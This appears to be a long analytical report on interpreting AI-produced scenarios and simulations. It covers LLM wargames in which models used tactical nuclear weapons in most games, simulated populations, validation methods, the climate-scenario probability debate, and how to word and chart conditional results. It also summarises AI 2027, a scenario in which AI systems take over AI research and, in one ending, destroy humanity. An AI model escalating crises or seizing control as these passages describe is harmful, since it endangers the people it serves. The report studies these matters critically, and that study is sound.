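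Many people blamed the essay for the volatility. Lichtenberg (2026), in the *Fortune* article *People are getting fake news on their phones*, wrote that it had "seemingly sparked" the swings and that, despite the label, it risked "mutating into fact" as investors shared it. The article gives no evidence of what those investors believed. Its headline also oddly treats the essay as a false report, though a labelled scenario is not a report. The essay could be wrong only about what would follow if AI displaced workers that quickly.

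Investors had other news to consider that Monday. The Supreme Court had just struck down many of President Trump's tariffs, and over the weekend Trump had responded by announcing a worldwide tariff of 15%. Anthropic also said that its coding tool could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many IBM mainframes still run, and IBM's shares fell by about 13%. Software companies had already lost about $2 trillion in value over the previous weeks, as investors worried about what Anthropic's models could do. The essay probably had some effect, since payment and delivery companies that it named, such as American Express and DoorDash, fell much more than the market. But nobody can say exactly how much of the day's losses it caused.

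The size of the fall also matters. Lichtenberg opens with a market that can move 6% because of a social media post, but later notes that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, was down less than 2% over the whole month. Suppose that investors expected a 38% loss if the scenario came true and no change otherwise. To lower share prices by 2%, they would have to raise its probability by

0.02 ÷ 0.38 = 0.053, or about five percentage points.

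Even if the essay had caused the entire month's decline, the probability of the crisis implied by market prices would have risen by only about five percentage points. If most investors had read the scenario as a forecast, prices should have fallen far more. This rough calculation ignores how investors weigh risk and distant losses, and an average can hide a minority who fully believed the scenario.

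A rise of a few points might even have been justified. The essay described a chain of events, from layoffs to unpaid mortgages, that some investors may never have considered. Those investors could learn from it, just as a forecaster asked about floods could learn from being reminded of earthquakes.

Whether the essay deserved that response depends on its economics, which several critics thought were poor. Robert Armstrong of the *Financial Times* pointed out that if AI produces an enormous amount, someone must be consuming or investing more. The economist Tyler Cowen argued that prices would fall until people could afford the extra goods, since the owners of AI could not otherwise earn their billions. If these critics are right, investors who sold because of the essay accepted a bad argument about what mass layoffs would cause, and a "not a forecast" label would not have corrected that mistake.

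Share prices are also weak evidence of what investors believed. An investor who understood the label and thought the essay was nonsense might still have sold on Monday morning, expecting less careful readers to sell in the afternoon. That sale would have helped to push prices down.

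## Establishing what an AI simulation's runs measure

The Citrini essay told one story, but an AI simulation can produce hundreds overnight, and readers then see the results as a percentage. "Escalation in 95% of runs" is easy to read as a 95% chance of escalation, so whoever produces the figure has to work out what it measures before passing it on.

### What a share of runs estimates

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same instructions can lead to different endings. Suppose a defence ministry simulates a border crisis between two nuclear powers 100 times, and 95 runs end in escalation. The 95% interval is about 89% to 98%, which roughly means that if the ministry kept repeating the same simulation, the share of runs ending in escalation would probably settle in that range.

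The interval covers only random variation between runs with one model, one prompt and one set of rules. Suppose two colleagues each rewrite the prompt, one by changing the order of the options and the other by describing the leaders in different words. Neither version is clearly worse than the original. The reordered prompt leads to escalation in 60 of 100 runs, and the reworded one in 20.

| Prompt | Share of runs that escalate | 95% interval with 100 runs | 95% interval if 10,000 runs give the same share |
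|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 89–98% | 94.6–95.4% |
| Second | 60% | 50–69% | 59–61% |
| Third | 20% | 13–29% | 19–21% |

With a hundred times as many runs, each interval is about a tenth as wide, but the highest and lowest shares are still 75 percentage points apart. The average of the three shares is 58%, but that figure depends on which versions people chose to run, as does the share of victories in the CSIS invasion games.

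Even if every prompt gave the same share of escalating runs, the ministry would need evidence that real leaders escalate about as often as simulated ones. With that evidence, it would have a conditional probability, like the 60% in the strait example, and would still need to account for how likely the crisis is.

Repeating an AI simulation, like repeating a human wargame, cannot correct an error built into every run. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at the US Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, conclude that finding a model's bias requires a comparison with something outside the model.

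Real simulations can be as sensitive to wording as the ministry's. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. They told the model that it was a strategic player trying to maximise its payoff, and changed only whether that description was laid out as a plain paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. The rate of cooperation differed by 76 percentage points between two of the layouts, with 30 runs of each. The same change moved another model's rate by one point. Reading the prompts would not have revealed these effects, so researchers have to vary their choices to find out which ones matter.

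### Nuclear use in Payne's games

Payne's 21 simulated nuclear crises became known for the finding that at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The same games give very different percentages depending on what one counts. The counts below are calculated from Payne's percentages and the number of games each model played.

| What is counted | Share |
|---|---|
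| Games with tactical nuclear use by at least one side | 95% (20 of 21) |
| Sides that used tactical nuclear weapons | 76% (32 of 42) |
| GPT-5.2's use of them in games without a deadline | 17% (1 of 6) |
| GPT-5.2's use of them in games with a deadline | 100% (8 of 8) |
| Sides that reached all-out nuclear war | 7% (3 of 42) |

Press reports of the results differed. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) said nuclear use occurred in 95% of games. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gave the same figure for signalling, which covers threats and alerts. Both reports are right, because 95% of games had nuclear use and 95% had nuclear signalling by both sides. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* put tactical nuclear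 use at about 75% of games, perhaps because it counted sides rather than games. It also reported that no model chose all-out war, although Gemini did so once.

Some of the coverage left out the set-up entirely. Live Science called nuclear escalation "unavoidable", and Axios ended with "AI likes nukes (for now). Prepare accordingly." OECD's *AI Models Consistently Escalate to Nuclear War in Simulated Military Scenarios* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, has a title that is true only if one battlefield strike counts as nuclear war. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) was more careful and included the warning that the findings can't be extrapolated to the real world. Some of the strong language came from Payne, whose blog post announcing the study, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), called nuclear use "near-universal".

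Some of the violence came from the rules of the game, which rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. The program also simulated accidents by replacing a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, with a probability of 5% to 15%. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games and caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. Payne had good reason to include them, since real crises involve accidents, but the share of games that end badly then depends partly on a probability the designer chose.

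League and Dawson simulated a crisis similar to Payne's but got a different result. They let two AI players set their own aims, and the players avoided war. The players avoided it again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. They ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a list, so League and Dawson say they cannot tell which difference mattered.

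A proposed experiment would run one fixed version of a model a few hundred times, varying whether the game sets the goals and whether players choose from a list. This would explain more than another thousand runs of either game.

Payne's results are direct evidence of how three models behaved under those rules, which matters if armed forces take advice from such models, but they are much weaker evidence about human leaders. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that games between language models provide data on language models, not on the human behaviour behind wars. They suspect the models escalate because published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with little about backing down.

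In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the London defence think tank RUSI, an analyst draws lessons about real crises from AI simulations. In the simulations, a side tends to use nuclear weapons first when it is about to lose a conventional war, before the state itself is in danger. The analyst reached similar conclusions from tabletop exercises. That agreement is less convincing because the models learned from the same literature that strategists read.

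### Model players against human experts

One way to calibrate model players is to have people play the same game. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play through a crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams in the same crisis. Over two moves, each team could choose from 21 actions, ranging from diplomacy to military strikes.

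GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, meaning the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o, the most capable of the three models, on 9, so a more capable model does not necessarily imitate people better. All three counts may be too high, because a comparison with only 48 human teams can miss moderate differences.

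The models did better at reproducing how people respond to a change. Lamparth and colleagues varied the accuracy of a new AI weapon, the training of its crew, and whether China wanted to escalate. Only China's attitude had a detectable effect on the experts' choices, and the same was true of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 also reacted to the crew's training. This is encouraging because planners often care more about the effect of a change than about the exact frequency of an action. But a model that ignored the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training would also have matched the experts on those two changes.

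The simulated teams also behaved too much alike. The researchers described every player on some teams as a strict pacifist and every player on others as an aggressive sociopath, and found no significant difference in what the teams did. The players rarely disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they should. A ministry that ran such a simulation with a hundred different teams would in effect be rerunning it with the same team.

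Adjusting the set-up to fix one mismatch could make another worse. When the researchers had the simulated players talk for longer, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became about as aggressive as the human teams, but they also chose more actions, which took them further from the human average. Newer models may be better at staying in character, but someone would have to repeat the comparison to find out.

### Simulated populations

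Other simulations use model personas to stand in for the public. The personas' average answers may match those of real people even when the spread of their answers or their response to a change does not.

Suppose a closed strait would make households cut their spending on imported goods by 20% on average, and a simulation gets this average right. If the real cuts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, about 16% of households cut this spending by more than 30%. If the simulated cuts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, only about 4 in 10,000 simulated households cut it by that much. A ministry using the simulation to plan emergency help would conclude that almost no households needed it.

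Simulated people often seem to vary less than real populations do. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a 2026 review by Wu and colleagues, in which most of the studies that checked for variation found this pattern.

The best results are impressive, though. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) re-examines a well-known 2023 study in which Argyle and colleagues tested whether simulated survey answers relate to one another as real ones do. For example, if party and religion are linked among real voters, they should be linked about as strongly among simulated ones. With the best set-up, the correlation between the simulated and real patterns was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. A simulation that good could help a researcher decide which questions to put in an expensive survey.

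With the worst set-up, the correlation was 0.23. A researcher needs real answers to know which set-ups are accurate, and a set-up that did well on one feature of the data was generally no better on others. The 0.84 also comes from recovering patterns in a survey that already existed. Choosing the set-up first and then predicting answers that nobody had yet collected would provide stronger evidence.

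*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), a review of simulated societies, found that many studies checked only whether the behaviour looked believable and did not compare it with real data. Believability is a poor test of a language model, because foresight experts in Kozachek's study could not reliably tell a model's scenarios from human ones. The review also found that even the most rigorous studies did not adequately establish *operational validity*, which means that a simulation's output is accurate enough for its intended purpose.

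*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) also describes validation as a central bottleneck, but reports some progress. One platform, AgentSociety, checks its simulated people against large surveys of real attitudes. That is a good test of whether they match what people think now, but a ministry simulating a closed strait also needs to know how people would react to shortages.

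### The checks, in order

Varying the set-up comes first because it takes little effort and can rule out a result before anyone spends time on harder tests. Before running anything, the producer should list the prompts, models and starting assumptions that an informed critic would accept, so that nobody can later keep only the convenient ones. It is usually better to split 1,000 runs across 20 set-ups, with 50 runs each, than to use them all on one. Fifty runs are enough to estimate the share of runs with a given outcome to within about 13 percentage points, which is enough to tell 60% from 20%.

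If a language model also acts as umpire, the producer should vary the umpire separately. Matlin (2026) points out in *Position* that model-written text in such games determines both what a player attempts and the result. Matlin argues that no wargame of this kind should inform policy without an auditable *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a particular use is safe. That standard is sensible for nuclear planning but probably excessive for a workshop meant to generate ideas.

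A difference between two conditions can be consistent across prompts even when the shares themselves vary widely. Suppose the ministry's three prompts, which gave 95%, 60% and 20%, all included a deadline, and that without it they give 70%, 35% and 5%. The ministry still doesn't know how often a crisis would escalate, but the deadline raised escalation by 15 to 25 percentage points under every prompt. Payne's comparison of games with and without deadlines is less clear because, as Payne acknowledges, the two groups also used different scenarios.

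The next check is to compare the simulation with real cases that the model could not have seen. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, simulated France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model seems to have been reproducing history from its training data, so a test on the real events of 1812 would have made it look very accurate. Safer test cases are unpublished survey results, or events after the model's training data ends, with web search switched off.

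Few real cases with known outcomes are available to test a simulation against, and a few successes prove little. If a simulation gets 8 out of 10 cases right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 49% to 94%. There are no cases of nuclear war between two states. Comparing model players with human ones can still help, but it shows only whether the models play the game as people do.

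The producer should then report what stayed fixed. This includes the exact model version, the full prompts, the available actions, the rules for winning, any built-in accidents, and the number of runs, including discarded ones. Ye and colleagues also want researchers to state which assumptions they did not test. A reader who knows that every run rewarded escalation can take that into account when interpreting the results.

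Finally, the producer can classify the result, and the class should accompany the figure wherever it goes.

| Class | What the producer has done | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | Run one set-up, once or many times | This is one way events could unfold under the assumptions |
| Sensitivity result | Found the same difference across varied prompts, models and starting assumptions | Changing this assumption moves the simulated outcome in this direction |
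| Validated forecast | Shown accuracy on enough unseen real cases of the same kind, and allowed for how likely the condition is | This outcome has roughly this probability in the world |

The trade ministry's 8.6% unemployment figure is an illustration, and so is Payne's 95% if someone uses it as evidence about human leaders. More runs would not change either classification. Ye and colleagues similarly call for the strongest checks when a simulation is used to evaluate a policy, because readers may take its simulated effects as reliable predictions.

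Forecasts are easiest to validate for events that happen often and soon. GovTech Singapore's Echo, for example, simulates reactions to draft government announcements. If the government then publishes the announcement, the agency can compare the simulated reactions with real ones. After several dozen announcements, it would know how far to trust the tool. Important straits rarely close, so the trade ministry will probably have to settle for a sensitivity result and get the probability of a closure from another source.

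## Deciding whether to give scenarios probabilities

Whoever issues the trade ministry's simulation has to decide whether to print the probability of a closure beside it. Climate scientists have argued for more than twenty years about whether to give their own scenarios probabilities.

### The case for a number

The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) presented 40 scenarios as "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence". Critics asked how likely emissions were to exceed one of the high scenarios at the end of the century, and whether the full set covered 90% of the probability or all of it. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report by the US Climate Change Science Program, says that the developers called the six main scenarios "equally sound" but denied that this meant they were equally likely.

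According to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), the climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued that if experts don't give scenarios probabilities, decision makers will assign their own, without the techniques experts use to control known biases. Many users of the scenarios did assign their own, according to *Global-Change Scenarios*, by counting scenarios or spreading the probability evenly over the whole range.

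Estimating a probability by counting scenarios can produce large errors. Suppose the strait has a 10% chance of closing, and the ministry simulates closures of three, six and twelve months, plus one future in which the strait stays open. A reader who counts the scenarios would put the chance of closure at 75%. If the ministry simulated six more kinds of closure, the reader's estimate would rise to 90%.

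Experts do not consider emissions scenarios equally likely. *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey in which 66 experts compared pairs of emission ranges for 2100 and judged which was more likely, and by how much. Each expert's probabilities were then calculated from these comparisons. When the experts assumed mild climate policy at best, only three had a median within the range of the highest-emissions family, which includes the successor to RCP8.5, and none had a median above it. Presenting the scenarios without probabilities therefore left out useful information that the experts had.

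The experts' median estimates of net carbon dioxide emissions also varied widely, from below zero, meaning the world would remove more than it emitted, to more than 100 billion tonnes a year. Some other experts refused to take part because they objected to assigning probabilities to scenarios at all. Anyone who publishes an average of such estimates should publish the spread too.

Supporters of probabilities also argue that detailed storylines make people overconfident. Detail makes a story seem more probable and makes it harder to think of other routes to the same outcome. But the people who answered Tversky and Kahneman's flood and invasion questions were giving probabilities, so asking for a number does not prevent this. It would probably help more to start with the outcome, such as unemployment above 8%, and list several ways it could happen before estimating anything.

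Some readers need probabilities. Rebonato (2024), in *Investor climate scenarios need to be probability-aware*, argues that investors need them for climate scenarios to be useful. What an investor should pay for a coal mine today depends on how likely each future is. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (2025) is a recent attempt to provide these probabilities.

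### The case against

In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes and "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur". Both had worked on the IPCC scenarios. A common argument for this position is that emissions depend on human choices, which nobody can predict the way a physicist predicts warming from a given amount of carbon dioxide.

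*Global-Change Scenarios* replies that forecasters routinely give probabilities for population and economic growth, which also depend on human choices, although they do less well with new technology. People who know less about a subject can state a wider range. The reply is convincing unless the range is too wide to be useful.

The argument from human choice is much stronger when the reader is the one making the choice. A forecast of their own votes would not have helped the members of parliament debating Brexit in 2018. *Global-Change Scenarios* describes a similar problem in climate policy. Suppose analysts leave out high emissions because governments will probably cut them, and a government then uses the remaining scenarios to conclude that cuts are unnecessary, even though those scenarios depend on the cuts. A port authority planning a sea wall has almost no influence over global emissions,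 so it can treat them as it treats the weather. The same scenario may therefore need a probability for the port but not for the government.

Other opponents think decision makers can often choose a policy without settling the probabilities. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) is about *deep uncertainty*, in which people do not know or cannot agree on how a system works, how likely its inputs are, or how to value the results. Analysts usually estimate probabilities first and then choose the policy with the best average result. Lempert and colleagues would start with the policies, test each one in many simulated futures, find those in which it does badly, and look for cheap ways to protect against them. They would then work out how likely those futures would have to be before another policy became the better choice.

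Suppose a reserve of spare parts costs the ministry €2 million a year and would save €100 million in a year when the strait closes. On average, the reserve pays for itself if the yearly chance of closure is above 2 ÷ 100, or 2%. An official who puts the chance at 5% and one who puts it at 20% can agree to buy it. If the reserve cost €10 million a year, the threshold would be 10%, and they would have to settle their disagreement before deciding.

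In *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020) argued against giving scenarios probabilities, as Hausfather and Peters had called for in a *Nature* comment. Flood defences take a long time to plan and may have to last more than 50 years, so a planner who considers only the likely range may face expensive changes later. Lawrence and colleagues prefer short-term actions that keep later options open, with warning signals agreed in advance to show when to change course.

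That is good advice for a sea wall that engineers can raise later. But Lawrence and colleagues accept that RCP8.5 is not among the most likely scenarios, which is already a judgement about probability. Choosing which futures to test a plan against requires more such judgements. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that their method is subjective too, and think the usual approach probably works better when there are few opportunities to hedge.

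*Global-Change Scenarios* concludes that the case for probabilities is strongest when a scenario mainly projects one quantity and weakest when it is a rich narrative. A long story has almost no chance of coming true in every detail, so a probability makes more sense for a broad class of futures, such as "the strait closes for at least 30 days this year". The report also considers probabilities more valuable when a scenario has many different readers, because the people who wrote the scenario cannot explain it to each reader. AI simulations are easy to copy and forward, which is a reason to include some indication of likelihood.

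### Between one figure and none

The simplest compromise is to rank the scenarios. The ministry could say that the strait is more likely to stay open than to close, and that a three-month closure is more likely than a twelve-month one. A similar statement about RCP8.5 might have prevented much of the confusion over it. But readers can't tell from a ranking whether "less likely" means 40% or 1%.

A range gives more information than a single probability. Suppose comparable straits closed in 4 of the 40 years on record. That is a rate of 10% a year, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 24%. If the simulation's conditional probability of 60% is right, the overall chance of unemployment above 8% is then between about 7% and 18%, far below 60%.

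Authors can also measure severity. Figueres, Montero Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess the severity of adverse scenarios*, a European Central Bank article on bank stress tests, score each variable against past crises. The average mild episode scores 0 and the worst scores 100. If unemployment peaked at 6% in a country's mild recessions and 10% in its worst one, the ministry's 8.6% would score

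100 × (8.6 − 6) ÷ (10 − 6) = 65.

The score means that the simulated slump is about two-thirds of the way from a mild recession to the worst on record. Readers could mistake it for a 65% chance that the slump will happen, so the ministry should describe the severity in words and leave out the score.

Figueres and colleagues also compare scenarios with forecasts. One of their measures uses a model of how economic variables move together to calculate how unusual the shocks would have to be to produce the scenario. The score is 0.5 when the scenario requires nothing beyond the baseline and approaches 1 as the required shocks become more unusual. The 2023 European stress test scored about 0.93 and the 2025 test about 0.90, so the 2023 scenario was slightly more severe.

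Another measure reverses that order. It forecasts a range for economic output given the financial stress in each scenario, and checks how far down that range the scenario's path lies. The 2025 scenario lies further down. Its writers therefore need to state which measure they used. Readers could also misuse this measure by forgetting that it assumes the financial stress occurs. If it does, output has a 5% chance of matching or falling below a path at the 5th percentile, but the overall chance is normally lower.

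An author who can't give a scenario a probability can instead publish a separate forecast beside it. The best-known AI scenario is an example in which the same authors published both.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far exceed human abilities. The story has two endings, and humanity is destroyed in only one. Eli Lifland, a co-author, discusses the endings in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

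The group published its timing estimates separately. Its authors have explained that they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI to reach human level, but that their medians were later. The most likely year can be earlier than the median. For example, suppose someone gives human-level AI an 18% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 45% after that. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 82% chance that it will arrive in a different year, and the median is 2030.

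Lifland's median estimate for the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that outperforms the best programmers, was 2030. The group's forecasting model gave December 2028, and Lifland added time for possible errors in the model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's latest revision, Lifland writes that 2030 now looks closer to the truth. A reader of *AI 2027* could therefore find three dates, from the story, a model and an author's overall judgement, and only the last was a full forecast.

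Some reporters treated AI 2027 as a prediction. *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) opens by stating that Kokotajlo "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". The article turns one of the scenario's endings into a dated forecast and treats AI Futures Project's later estimates as a retreat. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group complained of "substantial errors" in recent coverage, including a *Guardian* article. The complaint is fair, but the group had put a year in the scenario's title, and a year is easier to remember than a distribution. The scenario was also much closer to the group's own expectations than a stress test is, so readers had some reason to treat it as partly a forecast.

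The forecasts have moved in both directions. *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by FutureSearch, a company that contributed its own forecasts, reports that the authors' medians moved later during 2025 and that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's moved earlier again in the first months of 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones.

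The latest revision moves the dates slightly earlier still and estimates that AI has progressed at about 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Some events in the story have not happened, such as China merging its AI projects. A scenario can be roughly right about pace even if several of its details are wrong.

Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of estimating the date gave nearly the same answer. One extrapolates the length of tasks AI can complete, another how much AI speeds up programmers, and the third AI companies' revenue. But Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three, and the authors admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement would be stronger evidence if a different person had made each estimate.

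The update also settles what the forecasts assume. The authors had not been clear about this before, but the dates now apply only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. One of them gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. Suppose there is a 25% chance that governments intervene, and that intervention would cut the 60% to 20%. The overall probability would be

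0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.50, or 50%.

A reader who takes the 60% as the real-world probability is again ignoring a condition, this time in a work presented as a forecast.

### What a language model's probability is worth

An AI system can produce a probability for almost anything, so a reader needs to know how accurate its earlier probabilities were. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) cites two 2024 studies as evidence that forecasting systems built on language models were approaching the accuracy of human crowds on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Models have improved much since then. But many market questions are settled within months, and success on them is weak evidence that a system can forecast a rare event, such as the closure of a strait that has closed once in living memory.

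A useful track record requires many forecasts. If a system gives 20 events a 10% chance each, about two should happen. If the true chance were 20%, two or fewer would still happen about one time in five, so 20 forecasts are too few to detect the error reliably.

Consistency is quicker to test. Cho and Koshiyama gave 16 models 60 everyday situations and asked separately for the probability of success and the probability of failure. The two should add up to 100%, but for 14 models the total was too high, by an average of 4 to 17 points depending on the model. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, it was 5 and 8 points too low, respectively.

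Cho and Koshiyama call it optimism when a model's probabilities for success and failure add up to more than 100%, and pessimism when they add up to less. But their score would be the same if the two figures were swapped, so it measures how inconsistent the answers are, not which way they lean. The inconsistency could matter a great deal for rare events. A model that gives a strait a 15% chance of closing and a 95% chance of staying open has in effect given two estimates of closure, 15% and 5%. However, the situations in the test had more even odds, and newer models may be more consistent.

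Adding one encouraging or discouraging sentence, for example about a founder's experience, moved two models' estimates by a total of 21 and 26 points. Some of that movement is reasonable, since experience is relevant to whether a company succeeds, but the test does not establish how much. When an AI system writes a vivid scenario and then estimates its probability in the same conversation, the scenario contains many such sentences, and the system's own writing may move its estimate.

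When the text stated the base rate, such as a 25% acceptance rate, every model repeated it correctly. The models only had to read the number, but the result suggests that the best way to improve a model's probability is to find a relevant base rate and give it to the model. Telling GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic reduced its overestimate by only about a third.

### A rule for an AI system

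An AI system should give a single probability if the event has a clear definition and a deadline, and the number comes from many past cases, an active prediction market or the system's own record on similar questions. Before writing any story, it should ask in separate conversations for the chance that the event will happen and the chance that it won't, and check that the answers add up to 100%. The chance that a storm will close a port next winter could qualify if the port has decades of weather records.

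If past cases are few or good sources disagree, the system should give a range and the source of each end. The strait is one such case, with a range of 3% to 24% based on 40 years of records. A range widened only to sound cautious has no better basis than a single guess.

The system should say that it has no probability to give if the scenario's condition is the reader's own decision, if nobody can say what would count as the event, or if every defensible range is too wide to affect the decision. The last reason applies to the chance that two nuclear powers' leaders would escalate a border crisis to nuclear war, because there are no past cases to work from. The system should explain which reason applies, since readers will otherwise invent a number. It can still offer a ranking, a comparison with past crises, or the probability at which the decision would change.

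An adviser should not decline to give a probability just to avoid an awkward question. If the adviser recommends that the ministry buy the €2 million reserve to save money on average, that advice implies that the strait has more than a 2% chance of closing each year, and the adviser should say so.

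## Wording and displaying the result

An official may copy only one sentence or one chart from an AI system's answer. Nobody can predict which one, so the condition has to appear in every sentence and chart that contains an important number.

### A bad answer and a better one

Suppose the official asks an AI system to simulate a severe closure of the strait, and the system answers:

> After the closure, freight rates triple, two car plants halt production and unemployment rises to 8.63% by 14 November 2027. This is a hypothetical scenario, not a forecast. Many factors could affect the outcome, and AI can make mistakes.

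The warnings are true, but they would apply to any simulation. If the official copies only the first sentence, a colleague could easily think the strait has already closed.

A better answer would be:

> The ministry expects the strait to stay open and unemployment to be about 5% next year. If the strait closed for six months, unemployment could reach about 9% within a year, according to one simulated case. You asked for a severe case, and the simulation doesn't show how likely a closure is. The strait has closed in 4 of the past 40 years, which suggests a yearly chance of between 3% and 24%. A six-month closure is less likely than that. The result depends most on how long factories' stocks of parts last, which I assumed was four weeks. With twelve weeks of parts, the same closure raised unemployment to about 7%.

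The better answer begins with the expected case, because an official who needs a figure for the outlook will otherwise use the only one available. In experiments on corrections, a warning worked best when it also gave people something else to believe. If the ministry has no forecast, the system should say so and add that the 9% is not a substitute for one.

The answer should also state the quantity the official needs, so that the official doesn't have to work it out. Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen (2020), in *Coordinating expectations through central bank projections*, had 168 students forecast inflation and output in simulated economies. Students who saw the central bank's projections of inflation and output made smaller errors than those who saw no projections. Others saw only its projection of interest rates, from which they could in principle have worked out the other two. That helped when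 the economy was fairly calm, but not when it was volatile. Likewise, an official who wants the overall chance that unemployment will pass 8% should get that figure, if the system has a sound basis for it, rather than two probabilities to multiply.

The sentence containing the 9% starts with the condition. The condition is worded "if the strait closed" rather than "in this scenario" so that it still makes sense when someone copies the sentence alone. Readers may still overlook the condition, as the Reserve Bank of Australia found with its 2024 date.

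The answer also includes a note that the official asked for a severe case, so that nobody takes the closure in the scenario as a sign that the ministry expects one.

The better answer pairs the slump with a second scenario that keeps the closure but changes one assumption, which shows that even a six-month closure need not push unemployment to 9%. It doesn't use an economic boom as the second scenario because pairs of best-case and worst-case scenarios distorted people's business forecasts in experiments. It is unknown whether changing only one assumption avoids this distortion.

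The same comparison shows which assumption matters most. The system can vary each assumption across its plausible range and see which one changes the result most. Suppose that going from four weeks of parts to twelve lowers unemployment by two percentage points, while letting freight rates double instead of triple lowers it by 0.3. The official then knows to ask the car makers how many weeks of parts they hold, which he or she could not have learned from a general caveat such as "Many factors could affect the outcome."

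The better answer replaces 8.63% with "about 9%" and the calendar date with "within a year". Closures of three to twelve months gave results from 7.4% to 9.9%, so the second decimal is meaningless. Readers can also easily remember a calendar date and forget its condition, as happened with the year in the title of *AI 2027*. The exact output can go in an annex for anyone who wants to reproduce it.

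Most of these rules are inferences from related evidence.

| Rule | Support |
|---|---|
| Give the expected case, or say there is none | Inference from experiments on corrections and economic projections |
| Put the condition in the same sentence as the number | Inference |
| Say why the author chose this scenario | Inference |
| Show an opposed scenario | Inference, with experimental evidence against the usual best-and-worst pair |
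| Name the assumption that matters most | Inference |
| Leave out false dates and decimals | Inference from how people read forecasts without ranges |
| Show ranges with stated probabilities on a forecast chart | Direct experimental support, but for forecasts only |
| Put the condition inside the chart | Inference from interviews with policymakers |

### The Bank of England's chart experiments

The direct support for showing ranges comes from *Anchors aweigh?*, a Bank of England working paper by McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (July 2026). In the study, 300 members of the British public and 75 experts, including financial journalists and central bank staff, each saw five charts of inflation in invented economies and earned a bonus for correct answers.

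The paper compares six kinds of chart. The simplest is a *point forecast*, a single line that shows no uncertainty. The fan chart has bands covering 70% and 90% of likely outcomes. The others are a plain range, a box-and-whisker plot, a dot plot showing the forecasts of nine experts, and a "speedometer" with a needle on a dial.

About 80% of the public and more than 95% of the experts could find the most likely value on any of the charts. The two groups differed much more on uncertainty. A point forecast contains no information about uncertainty, so the right answer to "How much uncertainty does this chart show?" was "Can't tell". Half of the public chose it, and the other half thought the chart showed little uncertainty. When asked for the probability that inflation would fall within a given range, more than three-quarters of the public gave one for point forecasts and dot plots, although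 neither chart contained the answer. Nearly all the experts recognised that they couldn't tell.

With the fan chart, about half of the public and 80% of the experts gave the right probability, the best result for any chart. The other half of the public missed it even though it was printed in the chart's explanation. The speedometer was about as accurate overall for the public. The researchers prefer the fan chart partly because people found it easier to understand, and the experts especially disliked the speedometer.

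The second experiment looked at what happens when a forecast turns out wrong. People saw twelve years of past inflation and made their own forecasts for the next three years. They then saw the central bank's forecast, as either a point forecast or a fan chart, and could revise theirs. Next they learned the first year's inflation, which differed from the bank's forecast by a random amount, and revised again. Finally they saw the bank's updated forecast. The paper describes the sample both as 1,600 participants and as 1,600 observations. Everyone did the task twice, so 1,600 observations would mean about 800 people.

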